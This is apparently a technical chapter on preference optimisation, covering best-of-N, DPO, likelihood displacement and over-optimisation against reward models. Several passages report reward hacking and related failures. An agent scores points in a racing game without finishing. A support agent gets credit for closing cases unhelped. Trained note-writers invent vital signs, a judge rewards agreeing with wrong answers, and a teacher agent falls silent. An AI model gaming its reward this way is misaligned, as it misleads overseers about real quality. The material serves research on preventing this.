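The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the best of N draws. The formula gives 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. The divergences in the table are lower because the example has only four actions and repeated draws of the same action tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents the formula as an upper bound that is tight only under certain assumptions. Complete replies rarely repeat word for word, so the bound should usually be tighter for text.

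The formula also shows why best-of-N is practical only for small shifts. A divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates for every reply. Some developers instead do the repeated sampling once, during training. Aminian and colleagues mention Llama 2, which Meta fine-tuned on best-of-N outputs so that the model would produce similar replies in a single draw.

Soft best-of-N is a compromise between the two methods. It draws N candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). With N = 2 and β = 1, this is the same as drawing two actions and choosing between them with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which gives the refund agent probabilities of 0.78, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. As N grows, these approach the exponential optimum of 0.81, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.11.

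*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that soft best-of-N never moves further from the reference policy than that optimum does, whatever the value of N. An operator can therefore set the maximum shift by choosing β, then sample as many candidates as its computing resources allow. The paper also shows how to estimate the shift by computing log N minus the entropy of the N selection probabilities for each group of candidates, then averaging over many groups. The estimate's expected value is never below the true divergence, and it exceeds the optimum's divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats.

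### From the optimum to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula for π\* for the score:

r(a) = β log [π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + β log Z

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and the policy's log-ratio to the reference determines that reward up to a constant. At β = 1, the refund agent's optimal log-ratios are 0.23 for a lookup, −1.77 for a refund, −0.77 for a refusal and 1.23 for an escalation. Each is the original score minus log Z, which is 0.77.

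The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so β log Z cancels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the training loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β log [π(w|s) / π_ref(w|s)] − β log [π(l|s) / π_ref(l|s)])

This is the loss for training a reward model, except that β times the log-ratio, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, replaces the score. Training requires only the comparisons, the policy and a frozen copy of the reference policy. It does not sample new responses or use a critic.

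The gradient of the loss is

−β × σ(implicit reward of l − implicit reward of w) × [∇log π(w|s) − ∇log π(l|s)]

A gradient descent step therefore increases the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight σ is 0.5. Once the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 2, the weight is 0.12, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

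In the 2023 DPO experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on that classifier. On Reddit summaries with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best temperature. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO 58 percent of the time. In single-turn conversations, DPO roughly matched best-of-128. The public PPO model tested there did no better than its base model at any setting, so the conversation results are weak evidence about well-tuned PPO.

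DPO and reward-model training lead to the same policy in theory, if the policy can represent the optimum, the comparisons cover the relevant responses and training finds the minimum of the loss. In practice, each pair often has only one label. If the lookup beats the refund in every comparison, training keeps pushing the refund's probability towards zero at any value of β. Raheja and Pochhi describe a variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. The squared loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by a fixed amount, for example 1. With β = 0.1, the log-ratios would then differ by 10.

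### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the preferred response's log-ratio from 0 to −2 and the rejected response's from 0 to −7. The difference grows from 0 to 5, so the loss falls from 0.69 (−log σ(0)) to 0.47 (−log σ(0.5)). The preferred response is now about seven times less likely than under the reference policy, and the rejected one about 1,100 times less likely.

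A reward model could lower the scores of both the preferred and rejected responses without harm, but a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so if both fall, other responses must gain. For example, the probability of a preferred lookup could fall from 0.64 to 0.09 while that of a rejected immediate refund falls from 0.24 to 0.0002. The combined probability of refusing and escalating would then rise from 0.12 to 0.91, although no rater compared either of them with another response. The policy's KL divergence from the reference would be at least 1.7 nats. DPO does not measure this divergence during training because its loss uses only the two responses in each pair. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the KL constraint holds only at the optimum.

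Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden state and a vector for that token, so changing the hidden state changes every logit. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, and the logits of tokens whose vectors point in that direction rise most. If the policy instead had one independent logit per action, the step would raise the preferred action's logit, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred action would always become more likely.

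The table shows an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, in which the model learns to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their vectors is (1, −1), and the hidden state moves by that amount.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
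| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17 to 126, as the loss requires. But the two tokens have similar meanings and similar vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other removes most of what they share, and the difference happens to point towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to say whether they agreed with a statement. Each DPO run used a single prompt and two one-word answers. The preferred answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting they report. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and its opposite, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the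 notable gains went to harmless alternative spellings of "yes". These figures average the largest drop in each of ten runs. Since the drop occurs even with a single prompt and one-token answers, long responses and conflicts between training examples cannot be the only causes.

A second experiment tested safety training on chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. The researchers sampled two replies to each request and marked refusals as preferred to compliance. When both replies refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both replies were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

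A shop could make the same mistake by training its agent on pairs of refusals to fraudulent claims, preferring the more polite one each time. The agent might then start paying some of the claims. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models. The danger is greatest when most pairs contain two versions of the same correct decision.

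### Preventing displacement

To find the pairs most likely to cause displacement, Razin and colleagues defined the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's hidden states over each response and compares the two sums:

CHES = (sum for w) · (sum for l) − ‖sum for w‖²

A high CHES score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. Subsets with higher scores always led to larger drops in the log-probability of the preferred responses. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden states, did not predict these drops.

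In the safety experiment, training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. A team that bought 10,000 comparisons would therefore have used at most 1,500. It would waste fewer by collecting pairs in which one reply refuses and the other complies.

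A second remedy is to add an ordinary text-prediction loss, −α log π(w|s), on the preferred response. In the numerical example above, the DPO loss fell by 0.22 while the preferred response's log-probability fell by 2. With any weight α above 0.11, that change would have raised the total loss. In the safety experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data increased refusals more.

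Pairs can also interfere with one another. In tests on 64 prompts, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response and responses with similar meanings more likely. During training on many pairs together, the updates for one pair also affected related responses in others, which the paper proposes as another possible cause of displacement. Filtering by CHES score would not directly address this, because the score is computed from one pair at a time.

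Other remedies change the objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the derivation with other divergences, chosen to stop the method from driving both probabilities towards zero. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a bilevel method, in which one optimisation problem contains another. No remedy has become standard, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for methods of this kind.

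### Offline DPO and online training

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons, often between responses from an older or different model. As the policy changes, its own responses look less like those in the data. Online DPO instead generates new pairs during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring become the preferred and rejected responses. This brings back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, though training still needs no critic.

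Online methods can correct mistakes that a fixed dataset does not contain. If the shop's comparisons include only lookups and refunds, offline DPO gets no feedback on refusals, even if training makes them common. An online method would sample some of the new refusals and give them low scores. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a related theoretical result that, to guarantee convergence to the best policy, offline methods need data covering the responses of every policy training might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only for the best policy. A hybrid method keeps DPO's fixed comparisons but estimates the KL penalty on new samples from the current policy, so it would detect the kind of displacement in the lookup example.

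New samples may not fully explain the advantage of online training. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments on iterative DPO, which alternates between collecting new pairs and training on them. The experiments identified the separate preference model that labels the new pairs as a key reason for the method's advantage. Zhang then trained such a model on the fixed comparisons and used its predicted probabilities to train the policy offline. This performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42 percent. A predicted probability such as 0.7 also gives the policy a finite target, which a single label does not.

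Comparisons of DPO with online reinforcement learning depend heavily on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested both on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO, a token-level variant of GRPO, solved 32.5 percent of the problems, slightly fewer than the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO solved 58.0 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8 percent for DPO. The paper suggests that the larger model solved enough problems for its own correct solutions to become useful training data.

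The same study tested 20 versions of DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. Only one, SimPO, differed significantly from the original, and it did worse. SimPO has no reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Yet with a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO had the highest accuracy of the offline methods. A developer therefore cannot assume that the best loss for a small test model will also be best for a larger one.

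A program can check the answers to maths problems, so these results do not show how the methods compare when a preference model supplies the reward. The differences between the methods were also specific to the task. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter models' GSM8K scores were spread over 19 points, but their averages on three general reasoning tests were within 0.5 points of one another.

Developers still test the options on their own models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an October report on a family of open models, compares offline DPO, a length-normalised version, online DPO and ways of combining offline and online training. The tests vary the learning rate, the batch size and β, since a poor setting for one method could otherwise be mistaken for an advantage of another.

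The number of comparisons needed also depends on the goal. Kang compares finding the highest-scoring response with recovering the full probabilities of the KL-regularised optimum. He proves that, with offline data, the expected loss from choosing the wrong response shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, while the corresponding bound for the full policy shrinks only in proportion to one over that number. His result assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that the best response leads the others by a clear margin. Under those conditions, the shop could learn from a few comparisons that raters like escalation best, but it would need many more to know whether the agent should escalate in 11 percent of cases or in 20.

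## What happens when a policy is optimised too hard against a preference model

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum treats the reward model's scores as correct, but in the refund example they are only partly correct. The reward model scores an escalation at 2 and a lookup at 1, because raters like escalations, but the lookup has the higher action value (0.80 against 0.60). The table shows how the optimal policy's average return changes as the weight on the KL penalty, β, falls.

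| β | KL from reference | Average score | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.47 | 0.662 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.738 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.11 | 0.744 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 0.737 |
| 0.25 | 2.05 | 1.73 | 0.653 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.44 | 2 | 0.600 |

At first the policy stops choosing immediate refunds and refusals, which have low scores and low action values. After that, most of the increase in score comes from replacing lookups with escalations, so the return falls and ends up lower than before training. This is over-optimisation, which would look like steady improvement to a developer who watched only the score. Lambert describes the same pattern in real training runs, where the reward keeps climbing while results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

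### Why selection favours errors

A reply can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing the highest-scoring reply selects for overrating as well as quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

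The simplest case is one in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the share of an above-average score that reflects real quality is then

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 replies scores about 2.5 points above the average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. Errors of this kind make the score overstate the improvement, but they cannot make quality fall, and drawing more candidates would raise it further.

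Quality falls when the errors are worse among the highest scores. Suppose one reply in 100 exploits a flaw in the reward model, so that it outscores all the others although it is worthless. The quality of every other reply equals the share of replies that score below it. The average quality of best-of-N is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1)

This is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.81 for N = 10 and 0.36 for N = 100. With 100 candidates, 63 percent of the selected replies are worthless. Gao and colleagues give a reward model's bias towards long answers as a realistic example.

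### Measuring the peak with a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimisation directly is expensive because people would have to judge replies at many stages of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They scored 100,000 pairs of replies with it and labelled the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and used the gold model to measure the result.

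They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and fitted two curves:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats.

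| N | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Sixteen candidates give 79 percent of the largest possible gain. Increasing the number from 100 to 1,400 adds little, and increasing it further to 60,000 makes the result worse.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is a gain of 1.36 at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They tested the best-of-N formula more strictly, choosing it using data up to N = 1,000 and then finding that it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

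Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold scores of policies optimised against them peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less, but both peaked at about the same divergence.

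Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a divergence of 10 nats represents very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence, so in these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

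Methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the results but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

The gold model makes such measurements practical, but it is a reward model from the same family as the proxies, so they may approximate it more easily than they would human judgements. Measuring against it also misses cases where people's choices fail to reflect what they want. The fitted curves are therefore better evidence for the rise and fall than for where the peak lies in a system trained on human judgements.

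### How much more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best reachable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The derivation treats the rewards of replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the data contain no information about any others. If a fraction p of all replies suits a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the highest-reward reply from about 2pM. The expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, which gives the log M term. The KL budget imposes a separate ceiling of σ√(2K). With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, the two ceilings are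 equal at a budget of about 8.7 nats, and a larger budget cannot raise the limit.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to get 300 comparisons per prompt. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 replies each, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any number of candidates. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, a curve based on √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in this peak. When noise changed a third of the labels, the curve explained about 95 to 96 percent.

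If the law holds, extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by 40 percent. Doubling M to 600,000 would add less than 3 percent.

The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the close fit suggests. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. The square root clearly improved the fit only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, so the effect of having more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of having more varied ones. A shop that collected more comparisons on the same few refund requests might gain less.

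The theory describes the best reachable reward, which levels off once the budget is large enough. It does not predict how far quality falls when a policy goes past the peak. The experiments selected or reweighted existing replies and did not train a policy, and no people were involved. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the law still needs to be tested on human preferences.

### Heavy-tailed errors

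Developers use a KL penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high average score at almost zero KL divergence, while their real quality is no better than the reference policy's.

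A policy can raise its average score by producing extremely overrated replies only rarely. If it produces replies scoring above t with probability 1/t, they raise the average by about one point or more. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the reference policy's replies score above t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and with probability e^(−t) (a light tail).

| Score threshold, t | Frequency under the new policy | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
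|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

If the preference model's errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty per point of score gained approaches zero as the policy shifts towards rarer replies, so no fixed penalty weight can prevent the policy from exploiting those errors. With light-tailed errors, shifting to rarer replies does not reduce the penalty per point in this way. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise real quality without limit.

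The same researchers tested whether actual reward models give heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open models, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with one of them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of replies would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so the exploit was useless against that reward model. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and larger models may differ.

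If errors are usually light-tailed, heavy tails are unlikely to explain the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the scores fall because the errors depend on the quality of the reply. Suppose a reward model judges very good and very bad replies accurately but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling replies that it overrates, and stricter selection stops finding the best replies.

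A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but this can be a mistake when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both reached the cap.

A small divergence limits how far real quality can fall. If the return lies between 0 and 1, an inequality that Aminian and colleagues use implies that the average return cannot change by more than √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, it can fall by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the full range of the return, so the inequality guarantees nothing. The peaks in the examples above were beyond that point, at 6 to 7 nats.

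### When the reference policy is only an imitation

Using a KL penalty also assumes that staying close to the reference policy is safe. A language model's reference policy is a prediction of how people would write or act. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping a policy close to such a prediction does not keep it close to how those people would actually behave.

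Suppose the shop's staff never pay the same claim twice. In an unfamiliar situation, a model trained on their transcripts is uncertain and assigns a probability of 0.01 to a double payment. The KL divergence from the staff to the model is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the staff. A policy that always pays twice in this situation has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the model.

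Their theorem extends this to an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that fits the data, another behaves identically until an unprecedented event and then maximises the reward. Data from before that event cannot distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program keeps at least 2^(−20) of the first one's weight. A policy that follows the reward-maximising behaviour therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats, however long it continues.

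More training data barely helps, because the agent can still use simple events that have never happened. The argument is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous and the agent is capable enough to get it. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

An experiment with the language model Mixtral supports part of the argument. The agent played a teacher and received a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent's total KL divergence from it was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode. The agent learned to say nothing. This often led the student to say nothing too, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns, because Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence once the pattern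 had started. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the trained agent's in 85 percent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 percent at 20.

A policy with a divergence of 10 nats can always behave in a way that has a probability of only about 1 in 22,000 under the reference. Cohen and colleagues think that real teachers stay silent less often than that, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, though they had no human data to check this. The reward was also deliberately crude, so the experiment doesn't show how often a good preference model would lead to such behaviour. It does show why the total divergence of an episode matters, since 20 nats was enough to change the whole conversation even though it is less than 0.08 per token.

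One proposed solution is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it. If one such hypothesis rules out making a double payment, the imitator gives that action zero probability. The probabilities can then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the set of hypotheses includes the true one, a policy is at least as close to the demonstrators as it is to this imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

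### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

Developers can train an ensemble of several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Suppose three models score an escalation at 2.2, 2.0 and −0.5, and a lookup at 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Escalation has the higher average (1.23 against 1.0), but training on the minimum score would favour the lookup (0.9 against −0.5).

In experiments, ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. Models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the score is right.

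Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons corrects errors that appear only after the policy has changed. Gao and colleagues estimated from their reinforcement-learning curve that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, should add βd log k to the gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24.

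That prediction is probably optimistic. It assumes the constants stay the same in every round and the distances can be added together, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. Each round also requires new labels and another training run.

### Choosing how hard to select

With best-of-N, an operator can stop before the peak. In the example with one worthless reply in 100, the best choice is N = 9 or 10. Finding it requires a sample of replies with trustworthy quality labels, because the reward model's scores keep rising past that point.

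Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds this point, and report that it does significantly better than ordinary best-of-N. They also present a theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as N grows, which would make the search easy. This holds when quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. If quality rises, falls and rises again with the score, average quality can have two turning points as N grows, and the search could stop at the wrong one.

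The same algorithm can tune soft best-of-N, which sometimes picks a candidate with a lower score. Aminian and colleagues found that this helps most when the reward model is poor. A third option, best-of-Poisson, sets the number of candidates to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. It has only one number to tune, and if the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

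### Labelling the replies that training would reach

New labels are of little use if they miss the reward model's errors. If one reply in 100 exploits a flaw, a random sample of eight replies contains none of these 92 percent of the time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, which chooses replies that a policy might produce after optimisation.

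The method covers every reward function within a set distance of the current preference model. For each reply, it takes the highest probability that any policy optimised for one of these functions would give that reply, then rescales these values to add up to one. In practice, a developer can optimise a policy against the current preference model, sample replies from that policy and keep the less likely ones more often. People label the selected replies, and the developer uses the labels to correct the preference model before the final training.

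The researchers tested this on notes that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote from doctor-patient conversations. The judge's rubric rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs such as blood pressure. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for expert reviewers and labelled eight notes for each method, and another model used those labels to revise the rubric. The table shows the results after 128 DPO updates, averaged over three runs.

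| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method makes the judge safer than that it improves the note-writer.

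In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge raised the error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the rate above 33 percent, but correcting it with 256 envelope labels reduced the rate to 2.1 percent. The test allowed only two answers per question, so every error was easy to cover. The method also assumes that the judge is not too far from the truth, which a developer usually cannot verify.

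### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by score and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, the refund agent's top tenth contains all its escalations (probability 0.032) and enough order lookups to fill the remaining 0.068. It therefore escalates in 32 percent of cases and looks up the order in 68 percent. Its average return is 0.74, compared with 0.60 for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

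No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, this gives

Σ π_q(a|s) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(a|s) c(a), summed over all actions a

If the reference policy's mistakes cost the shop an average of 5 cents per case, the mistakes of a quantilizer with q = 0.1 cost at most 50 cents per case on average. The bound holds however wrong the scores are, even if their errors are heavy-tailed. Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q, because it can make an action at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

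The guarantee depends on the reference policy being safe and q not being too small. In the example with one worthless reply in 100, a tenth of the selected replies are worthless at q = 0.1, and all of them are at q = 0.01. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under somewhat stronger assumptions about heavy-tailed and independent errors, the average quality of replies selected this way returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises.

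For an agent, the bound on expected harm also depends on what the quantilizer selects. With q = 0.1, selecting whole trajectories raises expected harm at most tenfold. If the quantilizer selects each of ten actions separately, the factors multiply and the bound becomes ten-billion-fold.

### Exploiting a programmed scorer

A policy can also exploit a reward that isn't learned from data. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which an agent trained on a racing game got a high score without finishing the course. The program calculated the score as specified, but its developers had chosen the wrong thing to count. Similarly, if an automatic test gives the shop's agent full marks for every case marked "resolved", the agent can pass by closing cases without helping anyone.

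More comparisons can correct a preference model but not a programmed test, and an ensemble of identical tests would not help either. The developer has to rewrite the test or check the outcome another way, for example by looking for the refund in the payment records.

A KL penalty limits both kinds of exploitation, but only if it is strong enough. Suppose the reference policy closes a case improperly with probability 0.001, and an improper closure earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0.66. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy closes about 3 percent of cases improperly. At β = 0.02, it closes almost all of them improperly.

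Rubrics scored by a language model combine written rules with a learned judge. In the 2026 clinical-note experiment, the exploit came from a written rule that gave credit for documented vital signs, which the policy could satisfy by inventing them. Revising the rubric fixed the problem only when the labelled notes included examples of the exploit.

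## How agents use preference and value models to choose and learn actions

An agent can compare possible actions before acting, rather than take the first one its policy samples. To compare them, it can use a value model, which predicts how likely the task is to succeed after each action, or a preference model, which predicts how a judge would rank the actions. The numbers from earlier sections for the refund request are as follows.

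| Action | Policy (probability) | Value model (chance of a correct ending) | Preference model (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Issue the refund | 0.24 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Escalate to a person | 0.03 | 0.60 | 2 |

The policy proposes actions, and the other two models score them. Here the value model scores the lookup higher, while the preference model scores escalation higher. The agent's choice therefore depends on which models it uses and how it combines their outputs.

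### Multiplying probability by feasibility

SayCan, a robot system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), uses a language model to choose among a robot's skills, such as picking up an object or going to a place. The language model gives the probability that a skill is useful for the instruction, and a value function gives the probability that the robot can complete the skill from its current state. SayCan multiplies the two and selects the skill with the highest product. For example, if someone asks for a sponge and none is within reach, picking one up would be useful but infeasible, so the robot should first go to where the sponges are.

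The feasibility estimates can come from different methods. For picking up objects, the researchers rescaled a trained value function so that its minimum meant "impossible" and its maximum meant "successful". For going to a place, they used the distance to it.

Suppose the shop's order database is down, so a lookup works only 5 percent of the time, while refunds and escalations work 95 percent of the time and a refusal always works. The products are 0.03 for the lookup, 0.23 for the refund, 0.09 for the refusal and 0.03 for the escalation. The agent would issue the refund without looking up the order, because the refund is much more likely to succeed. Feasibility is only the chance that an action can be carried out. Whether the action is wise is still judged by the policy's probabilities, which in this example don't take the outage into account.

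### Tree search with a prior

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, looks further ahead. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the move probabilities as a "first glance" at the board that determines the order in which the search considers moves. The search then simulates continuations, and at each position it follows the action with the highest value of

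Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

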